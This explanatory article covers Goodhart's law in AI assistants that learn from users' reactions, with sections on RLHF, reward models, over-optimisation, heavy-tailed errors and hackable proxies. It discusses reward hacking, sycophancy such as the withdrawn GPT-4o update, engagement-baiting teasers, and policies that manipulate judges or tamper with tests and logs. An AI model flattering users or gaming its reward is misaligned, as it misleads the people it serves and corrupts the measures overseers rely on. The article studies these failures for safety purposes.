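# Goodhart failures in AI assistants that learn from their own users

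## What is a personal-data loop, and what is Goodhart's law?

A personal-data loop is the cycle in which an AI assistant reads a person's data, acts on it, records how the person reacts, and uses that record to shape what it does next. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone uses it as the target. The law is relevant to the loop because an assistant cannot directly observe whether it has helped anyone and has only clicks, ratings and return visits to go on. A developer who tunes the assistant to raise those numbers will probably succeed, whether or not the assistant becomes more helpful.

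Suppose an assistant has permission to read a user's calendar, messages and sleep records. Each morning it sends her one insight, a claim about her that it has inferred from the data, such as "you sleep about an hour less on nights when you answer work messages after ten." It then records whether she opens the insight, whether she taps "agree" and whether she returns the next day. The assistant's true goal is her benefit, as she would judge it on reflection and with full information. Nobody can log that benefit, so the developer instead optimises proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as opens, agreement and return visits.

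This assistant is invented, but it closely resembles a real product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a feature that works overnight on a user's chat history, direct feedback and memory (the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a person) and presents a set of cards the next day. Users can connect Gmail and Google Calendar, both off by default, and can give each card a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Pulse keeps that feedback and uses it for later cards, though users can view and delete their feedback history, according to an OpenAI help page. Cards disappear after a day unless the user saves them or asks a follow-up question, and the launch post describes the product as "meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling". So OpenAI has stated something like a true goal and collects a proxy for it, as any developer in its position would have to. This shows that a company has put all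 the parts of the loop into one product, but it isn't evidence that Pulse has drifted.

### Once round the loop

On Tuesday night the assistant gathers its data: three late meetings, forty messages, and five hours and fifty minutes of sleep. The data is already incomplete because the calendar has no entry for the argument at dinner.

The assistant infers several possibilities from these data. Late messages may be cutting into her sleep, her Tuesdays may be too full, or she may cope unusually well under pressure, given that she answered everything. A few weeks of noisy records will fit all three about equally well.

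The assistant then produces an output. It chooses one claim to make, how to word it, what tone to use and when to send the message, and learning can change each of these choices.

She opens the message on Wednesday, taps "agree", and returns on Thursday. She may have agreed because the claim was true, because it was pleasant to read, or because the button clears the screen, but the log entry is the same in each case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of information compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so very different behaviours can score the same. The paper's example is a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument that earn the same mark.

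The update closes the loop. The assistant may save a note that she responds well to this kind of insight, or the developer may retrain the model on the log. Either way, messages like Wednesday's become more likely. The proxy now replaces the true goal, because the assistant gets better at producing the tap, which until now was evidence about her.

The next round starts from data that the assistant has partly shaped. If Wednesday's insight led her to change her bedtime, Wednesday night's sleep record already reflects it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call this effect, where a model changes the environment it learns from, performativity. Their standard example is a recommender system whose suggestions change what its users do.

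### Policy, reward and reward model

A policy is a model's rule for choosing outputs. It assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. Given Tuesday's data, for example, it might assign 30% to the claim about late messages and 5% to the compliment about coping under pressure. Training the assistant changes these probabilities.

The reward is the number the training process assigns to an output. A developer working directly from the logs might give one point for an "agree" and half a point for a return visit. Whoever writes that formula is choosing the proxy, even if they don't think of it that way.

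Reinforcement learning connects the two. The policy produces an output, the process scores it, and an adjustment makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times, and no step checks whether the score reflects what it is meant to measure.

Users react to only a tiny share of the messages an assistant could send, but training needs scores for far more, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements and score the messages. In the usual recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores whose difference gives the odds that people will prefer one to the other. Under the standard formula, a one-point lead means a predicted chance of about 73% that people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Training then adjusts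 the policy to maximise its average score minus a penalty for how far it has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. For the morning insight, this adds a second proxy, because the reward model predicts the user's tap, which is already a proxy for her benefit.

By Wang and colleagues' definition, a proxy reward can be wrong about amounts and still do no harm, as long as it ranks any two outputs in the same order as the true goal would. Training then pushes the assistant in the right direction. The proxy fails when it ranks an accurate but unwelcome insight below a pleasant but empty one. Reward hacking is the general name for scoring well on the reward in ways that do not serve the true goal. Over-optimisation means training on a proxy past the point where performance on the true goal stops improving and starts to fall.

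### Where the law comes from

At the end of the 1960s, the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, to find out how predictable the demand for money was. His results, published by the Bank in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. If that relationship held, interest rates alone could control the amount of money, and the Bank used this as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending. After the limits were lifted in 1971, banks began to compete for deposits by paying better rates. Bank lending and broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing deposits) rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, and Goodhart's equation failed within a couple of years of its estimation. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart, who tells the story in his memoir *Whither Now?*, attributes a large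 part of the failure to the change of regime itself. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper reprinted in Goodhart (1984), he called running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Equations of this kind became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, but Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for a narrower measure, M1, remained reliable. Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the original wording, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Wang and colleagues give the version that most people now know: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The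 popular version loses a useful qualification by dropping "tend to", because a measure can withstand a good deal of light pressure.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms. All four can affect the morning insight, often together.

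Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. In the simplest case, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. If an assistant drafts ten insights and sends the one with the highest predicted agreement, that insight is probably good, but the predictor probably also overrated it. If real worth and error follow bell curves of equal width, an insight that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in worth. Sending it is still the right choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, treats this as the easiest form to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. These claims can both be right, because the discount corrects the estimate of an insight's worth but doesn't remove the error from the proxy.

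In extremal Goodhart, optimisation carries the system outside the range where the relationship between the proxy and the goal was observed. Suppose that on ordinary mornings, users find more specific insights more useful. A reward model trained on those mornings rewards specificity, so the policy moves towards messages more specific than any in the data, such as one that names a friend and gives the minute she stopped typing. The sleep records can't support that much detail, but the score keeps rising because the reward model has fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a change of regime, where a different process takes over beyond some boundary. For example, nearly everyone would open a message that hinted at a heart problem, whether or not it was useful. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the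 step from interpolation to extrapolation, and notes that the sharp change in behaviour makes extremal failures harder to anticipate.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between a measure and the goal it stands for. Users who return the next day tend to have benefited from the previous day's insight, so returns are decent evidence of benefit as long as nobody tampers with them. If the assistant learns to end each message with a teaser about the next day's insight, more users return without having benefited more, and returns become worse evidence of benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this requires no statistical mistake; a teacher who alters grades makes them useless as a measure of learning, however well they measured it before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers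 happen to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with goals of its own. For example, a marketer who learns how the assistant picks its material could write emails that end up in people's morning insights. It is harder to say whether the policy itself can be the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because its models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that its results might break down once models could. That reason is weaker now, since by 2026 a survey by Wang and colleagues included manipulating the judge and tampering with tests and logs as kinds of reward hacking.

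*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not feel like anything the original law was about. The second objection seems historically fair, since Goodhart's equation failed after banks changed their behavior, which is more than ordinary noise. The teaser at the end of the message illustrates the problem with "adversarial". The same teaser counts as causal if the policy is merely the developer's instrument and as adversarial if the policy is an agent in its own right.

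### Three drifts

The four variants describe how a proxy comes apart from the goal. Where the assistant ends up depends on which signal it learns from.

An assistant that learns from what users open and how often they return drifts towards maximising engagement, meaning any observed use, including replies and session length. It starts to favour insights that provoke curiosity or worry, and it has an incentive to give users half a finding today and the rest tomorrow.

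An assistant that learns from the "agree" button drifts towards approval (expressed positive reactions). The user agrees most readily with what she already believes or likes to hear, so the assistant replaces the insight about late-night messages with the one about how well she copes. This is sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise where correction or qualification is needed. The best-known case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

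The drift towards confirming the assistant's own conclusions is less familiar. Suppose the assistant infers in March that the user sleeps badly after seeing her sister. She taps "agree", half awake, and the assistant stores the claim. In April it uses the claim to interpret an ambiguous night, finds a match, and becomes more confident, even though it has no new facts about her sleep. The reward here is self-validated, which means that it depends on the system's own judgement, confidence or consistency, or on reactions that its own output has shaped. The loop lacks an external anchor, which is evidence about the true goal that the assistant's outputs have not influenced.

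These drifts can conflict. A user may open an alarming insight but not agree with it, or may agree with a soothing one and then see no reason to come back. Confirmation can continue even while the open and agreement rates stay flat.

None of them requires an assistant that intends to manipulate anyone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's framework, regressional and extremal effects need only a rule that keeps whatever scores above a threshold; only the adversarial variant involves another agent's goals. They mention evolution as one form of such selection, where each generation comes from what the previous round kept, and the morning loop works much like that. Suppose the assistant has a candid style and a flattering style, and at first uses each on half of mornings. Users agree with candid insights 50% of the time and with flattering ones 60% of the time, and each update scales a style's share in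 proportion to its agreement rate. Although the update rule doesn't refer to flattery and nobody at the company asked for it, the flattering style has 86% of mornings after ten updates and over 97% after twenty.

Training a model on approval also doesn't guarantee that it will aim for approval. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective exactly, because its capacity, its data and the search for good parameters all fall short of the ideal. They also argue that strong optimisation of general-purpose systems is liable to end in loss of control, but that conclusion needs further premises about agents that resist correction. The morning insight can go wrong even if none of those premises holds. Nearly every insight the assistant sent on a given day could be a compliment, and an auditor who searched its reasoning might still find no plan to flatter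 the user.

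## How do users' reactions get into an assistant's training?

Users' reactions can change an assistant in two main ways. The developer can turn them into rewards that adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its outputs), or use them to decide which version of the model to release. An assistant can also save reactions as notes. For example, *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores each user's corrections in a memory without changing the weights.

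### Ratings as one reward among several

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how user ratings enter its training. OpenAI first trains a ChatGPT model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April 2025 update added another signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

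The weight given to each signal can change which message scores higher. Suppose the developer of the morning assistant scores every message from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for approval. A candid insight gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a compliment gets 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has a fifth of the weight and accuracy has the rest, the candid insight scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.64. If approval has three fifths, the compliment scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. The order flips when approval has more than half the weight.

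OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights. In what it called an early assessment, it said it believes the changes in the April update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so an outsider can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, which a user copied to OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

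*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares different weights for user reactions in training. Its reward model predicts the chance that a user will leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The researchers trained one model with no weight on that prediction, one with a moderate weight and one with an aggressive weight, then gave each at least a million prompts from live users. They compared the three by counting Love reactions, which the training had rewarded, so a higher count shows that the training worked but is little evidence of whether users were better off. Reward hacking was also visible in the aggressive version.

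### Learning from what users type next

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while in 26.51% the user tried a request again and added clarification or other feedback. The team, most of it at Meta, turned those follow-ups into training data with a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which has two versions.

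One method trains the model on rewrites guided by users' replies. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her week and then replies "shorter, and give me the actual hours." The model rewrites its first answer to fit that reply, and the two answers become a training pair in which the rewrite is labelled as better. Direct preference optimisation then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. If this works, the model gives the short answer with the hours the first time.

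The other version, user-based rewards, covers requests the user didn't follow up on. A language model reads her past conversations and summarises her preferences as a "persona", such as a liking for statistics and concrete evidence. The assistant then writes 64 candidate answers to one of her requests. A reward model scores each answer against the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair. The user never sees the 64 answers, so the training uses the reward model's guess at her reaction.

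The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They tested it on the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users, which they had held back, and had OpenAI's o3 model compare the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. In one comparison, o3 simulated how the user would rate the two answers. The original Llama won 32.5% of the time, and the model trained on rewrites, with the persona added to its prompt, won 54.9%. The win rate for personalisation alone rose from 38.2% to 62.5%. Ten human participants, who judged 50 turns each, preferred the two trained versions to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

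These are all measures of satisfaction, mostly predicted satisfaction. Nobody asked the WildChat users whether the new answers would have helped them. The closest thing to an independent check is a separate experiment on reasoning, where average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Those benchmarks have right answers, which a morning insight usually lacks. The experiment also used simulated users, whose complaints came from a dataset in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, whereas a real user will sometimes object to an insight because it is correct.

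Real feedback was also too noisy to use unfiltered. When the researchers trained on every rewrite, the gain on the user-based test was only 2.5 points. It was 23.4 points when they first used reward models to remove low-quality examples, including any rewrite that scored below the answer it replaced. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on using models to select which user reactions to train on.

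### Updating an assistant while someone uses it

RLHI learned from a fixed set of old conversations, although Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps learning this way for OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's device while its model runs on a server. The system treats each message from the user as both a new request and a reaction to whatever the agent did last.

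A judge model reads the assistant's last output together with the user's next message. It scores the output +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward for the whole output. A reply like "Thanks, looks good" counts in the output's favour, and asking the same question again counts against it. The paper calls this the evaluative signal.

The judge also looks for a directive signal, which is a correction that tells the agent what to do differently. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses this into a short hint. The training then goes as follows:

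1. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and asks the same model, at each point in its earlier response, how likely it now finds each of the likeliest next words (strictly, tokens, which are often parts of words).
2. It compares these probabilities with the ones the model gave without the hint.
3. It makes words that the hint favoured more likely and words that the hint disfavoured less likely, even when the hint is absent.

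A word whose probability rises from 10% to 20% under the hint gets a push of ln 2, or about 0.69, scaled by how likely the word was before the hint. Some hints shifted probabilities so much that training became unstable, so the researchers capped the push. The cap was 1 in the personal-agent tests, so any change by more than a factor of about 2.7 counted as 2.7. When there are several candidate hints, the system picks the one that best preserves the model's own most likely words, since a vague or off-target hint tends to shift the model toward strange ones.

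Every scored turn produces a vote, but only some messages contain a usable correction, so the system combines both signals in one update. In these tests, it ran a training step after every 16 samples. The server keeps answering requests during training and switches to the new weights at set points, so the user doesn't have to wait.

A language model simulated the users in the tests, and each user had a preference that the opening message did not reveal. A student wanted homework answers without the bold text and numbered lists that make writing look AI-generated. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments, which the test identified by phrases such as "well done!" The agent succeeded once its first reply satisfied the preference in three consecutive sessions. When one model learned from all three users together, it took an average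 of 10.3 sessions to succeed using both votes and hints, 14.1 using votes alone, and 29.7 using hints alone. Two systems that store memories instead of changing weights took 14.5 and 14.9. When a separate model learned from each user, the advantage over memory nearly disappeared (15.0 sessions against 15.1), and for the student both memory systems were faster (13.4 and 15.6 sessions against 19.2).

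Wang and colleagues did not separately measure benefit to the user in these tests. An agent could pass the teacher's test by writing "excellent!" under a wrong answer. In the student's test, the agent succeeds by helping him hide that he didn't do his homework, which he probably wouldn't appreciate on reflection. The judge was also the same small model as the agent, so part of the reward came from the model's own interpretation of the user.

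### A/B tests as selection

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a product to a random group of users, leaves the others on the old version, and compares the two groups. If the company ships an update only when users on the new version are at least as likely to keep coming back, it is selecting models for retention, even if it has never used retention as a reward in training.

The selection works because updates have side effects. A change meant to tidy up formatting may also make the assistant slightly more agreeable, or more likely to end each answer by suggesting another question. The company ships the update if the side effect keeps people using the assistant, and discards it if the side effect annoys them. This resembles evolution, with updates in place of mutations. It also resembles a crude form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 for "ship" and 0 for "discard".

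Even on this argument, each A/B test supplies very little pressure. It yields one bit of information, a yes or no on a whole package of changes, whereas a training run scores many separate responses. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year. Five yes-or-no decisions can't have taught it much, and A/B testing probably hasn't played a major part in shaping models so far.

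Even a single yes-or-no launch decision can let through a bad model. Before launching its April 2025 update, OpenAI ran a small A/B test that looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it on that basis. Thumbs ratings were part of both the update's training and the test, so the test was a poor check on the training. The test's use of usage patterns is documented, but it is a guess that retention in particular decided the launch.

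At least one product openly uses retention to choose between versions of its assistant. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that improves the standing instructions of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Each cycle collects conversations, uses them to produce new candidate instructions, and tests one to three clinically reviewed candidates against the current version. The primary metric is the share of users who return the next day. Candidates that do worse on offline tests for safety or sycophancy are rejected, regardless of their retention. Choosing among at most four versions provides no more than two bits of selection per cycle, but the cycles repeat, and the candidates come from a directed search rather than from chance.

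The paper defends using retention as the metric. The app logs it automatically, whereas symptom questionnaires are a burden and many users stop filling them in. People who use Ash more also improve more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. That is useful evidence, though people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app. It also doesn't settle whether the correlation holds once instructions are chosen to increase retention, which is the causal Goodhart problem.

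A live test can also correct a faulty reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows Meta's social chatbots through eight versions after their public launch in July 2024, and compares them on how widely and how deeply people engaged. For version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic rated the new version better in over 70% of comparisons, yet engagement fell when real users got it. The A/B test caught the error because it measured engagement, so it would have missed a version that raised engagement in ways that harmed users.

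### What providers of daily briefings disclose

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was retiring Pulse and moving its daily updates into scheduled tasks, as Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reported. One reason, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, was strong engagement with tasks inside Pulse, which the company took as "showing that people value having a dedicated place for proactive work". Usage was therefore a factor in OpenAI's decision about which product to keep.

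According to the same help page, Pulse conversations in a user's chat history could be used for training if she had switched on "Improve the model for everyone", but content from Gmail and Google Calendar could not. It is less clear whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be. *Openai really really wants you to start your day with chatgpt pulse*, apparently a copy of a press report on the launch, cites Kaplan, of OpenAI, as saying that a user's feedback would improve only her own Pulse the next day. That is weak evidence, but it fits the help page if ratings adjusted the next morning's cards and only conversations reached training.

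The replacement can read more of a user's data, but OpenAI discloses less about how it handles feedback. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, tasks can draw on Gmail, Slack and GitHub, and on a user's health and financial information where those features are available. Tasks that monitor something can use information from their previous runs, and inactive tasks may pause automatically. The page doesn't mention ratings or the use of reactions in training. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that the company's newer proactive assistants, called dots, "learn what matters to you" and are better at remembering how a user likes to work. That could mean saved notes, retraining or both.

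Google's equivalent is Daily Brief, a morning digest in its Gemini app that reads Gmail, Calendar and past chats. Google's announcement, *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, describes it as "designed to be your first stop every day", which is a goal about how much people use it. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google later made it free in the US. A Google help page lists the reactions that shape later briefs: chatting about an item, marking it complete, dismissing it, and rating it "Helpful" or "Not helpful". Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says the company uses prompts and responses for training after filtering or obscuring personal data. It also asks users to give a thumbs-down when the model connects unrelated parts of their lives.

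Google describes a loop in which each user's personal data shapes that user's briefing, as OpenAI did for Pulse, and both companies say that conversations can be used to train their general models. It is an inference that "Not helpful" on a briefing item becomes a reward in the next model's training, or that return visits determine which version of the briefing is kept. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o makes both plausible, because OpenAI used ratings and usage in those ways, but the account concerns an ordinary chat model in 2025 rather than a briefing. Neither company describes retraining a model on one person's replies while that person is using it, as OpenClaw-RL does.

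## What happens to the real goal as a proxy is optimised harder?

What happens to the real goal depends mostly on the errors in the proxy. If extreme errors are rare and the errors are unrelated to the goal, the goal keeps improving, though by less than the score does. If extreme errors are common enough, the score can climb without limit while the goal stays where it started. If the proxy tends to overrate outputs that serve the goal badly, the goal can improve for a while and then fall.

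### Selecting on a noisy score

The assistant described earlier drafts several insights and sends the one with the highest score. Each insight's score is U = V + X, where V is its real worth to the user and X is the error. If V and X are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), an insight that scores u has an expected worth of u/2, as in the earlier example. This is because V and X have the same distribution, so each contributes half of u on average.

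If the distributions of real worth (V) and error (X) differ in width, the share of the score that reflects real worth is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If the error has twice the standard deviation of V, it has four times the variance, so only a fifth of the score reflects real worth.

Selecting harder still improves the result in this setting. The best-scoring of 10 drafts has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected worth of 1.1. For the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so the expected worth roughly doubles even though the gap between score and worth does too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes more generally that this kind of noise alone would never make the true goal fall as the proxy rose.

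### When the errors have heavy tails

Extreme errors are very rare under a bell curve but much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose worth still follows a standard bell curve, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ (for x above 1). An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 drafts, while a worth above 10 occurs about once in 10²³, so a score above 10 is almost certainly due to error. The average worth of drafts that score above 10 is about 0.3, compared with about 5 when the errors follow a bell curve. With heavy-tailed errors, the average falls to about 0.03 for drafts that score above 100.

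Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the score's error is independent of worth and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average worth of outputs scoring above a threshold tends to the average worth of all outputs as the threshold rises, so in the limit selecting on the score is no better than picking at random.

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to guard against this by keeping the policy where the reward model is fairly accurate. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. Because it is an average, a policy can make a few very rare outputs far more common and still have a low KL divergence.

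Under the 1/x³ error distribution, messages with errors above 1,000 originally turn up once in a billion. If training makes them turn up once in 100, the average score rises by more than 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. Messages with errors above a million originally turn up once in 10¹⁸. Making them turn up once in 100,000 also raises the average score by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The new policy behaves like the old one on all but one morning in 100,000, when it sends an absurd message that scores a million.

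Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy can reach any target score within any limit on KL divergence above zero. If real usefulness is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting one can't be much more useful. The score can therefore grow without bound while usefulness barely improves, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together under the usual penalised objective, and worth might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target, where one way to keep raising the score is to make the rare absurd outputs more extreme while ordinary quality slips back. A bounded reward rules this problem out. In the morning assistant,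 a raw tap counts as 0 or 1, so it can't cause the problem, but minutes of use or an unbounded reward-model score might.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores roughly followed a bell curve on ordinary text from a Llama chat model, but were ambiguous on random strings. The smaller model's scores on random strings also roughly followed a bell curve. The high-scoring strings found by an adversarial search were all very improbable. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

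Light tails aren't enough on their own, because the error may depend on the worth. Suppose that the reward model scores very good and very bad insights exactly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones, whose worth lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of worth. Even so, the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre insights, because only they can get a large lucky error, and the average worth behind an extreme score never gets far beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0. By the formula it looks more like 1, but either way it stops growing.)

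### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation, but measuring it properly takes a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by a team at OpenAI, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, whose scores counted as the true goal. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

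They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, much like the drafts above. The other method was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

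The starting policy scores zero. The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. Their fitted values depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve gives a gain of 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and returns to zero at d = 10. In general, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the peak cancels the whole gain. These values of a and b are only for illustration. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take roughly 200 billion drafts per message, while the study stopped at 60,000, or d of about 3.2, so the declines it recorded came at smaller values of d.

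The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The curve always reaches zero at about 2.7 times the d of its peak. But the same d doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for a similar gain. The formula also can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

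The team found both formulas by trying out shapes on data, without a theory behind them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same distance, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner, though this compares only two sizes.

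These experiments all used GPT-3 models, and the gold model was itself an imperfect copy of human raters. The study also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what is good for them, which is the larger worry for a personal assistant.

Later experience supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at the proxy even on new examples, so measuring the proxy on held-out data won't reveal the problem.

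His lecture also describes a case from April 2025, when Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for those voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. When the site later ranked the released version, it placed far lower. The case shows how much tuning for votes can raise a model's ranking, but it doesn't provide a measured over-optimisation curve, because nobody tracked a single model past its peak.

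Kwa and colleagues found the 2022 results puzzling. The open reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, and if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true goal, the gold score should have kept rising. They favour the explanation that the errors were not independent, but allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### When is a proxy hackable?

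The curves describe what happened to particular models. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is possible for the true reward to fall as the proxy reward rises. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from some policy in the set to another raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward.

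Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because increasing the proxy reward never reduces the total value to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since the robot can score higher by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms. The exact value of each room can also matter. Rewarding all three equally is unhackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom then earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth just 2.5 to the owner.

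The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model chooses outputs with probabilities, and that makes safe proxies much harder to find. Suppose the morning assistant has a useful insight worth 1, a bland tip worth 0.5 and a wrong claim worth 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.7 and 0. The proxy ranks the three messages correctly. Now compare two policies:

| Policy | Average worth | Average proxy score |
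|---|---|---|
| Useful insight on 60% of mornings, wrong claim on 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bland tip every morning | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score but lowers performance on the real goal. A proxy that ranks every output correctly will still lead to the best output if training runs to completion, but before then it can reward changes that make the policy worse.

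Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. If a policy's probabilities can vary freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does, apart from trivial cases where one of the rewards is the same for every policy. This remains true if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. For a finite list of policies, though, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A developer who picks among three fixed versions of an assistant is in this easier case, but the theorem doesn't show that retention is one of the safe proxies.

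A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, as the paper stresses. Its definition calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, including policies that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this version and describes it as less strict.

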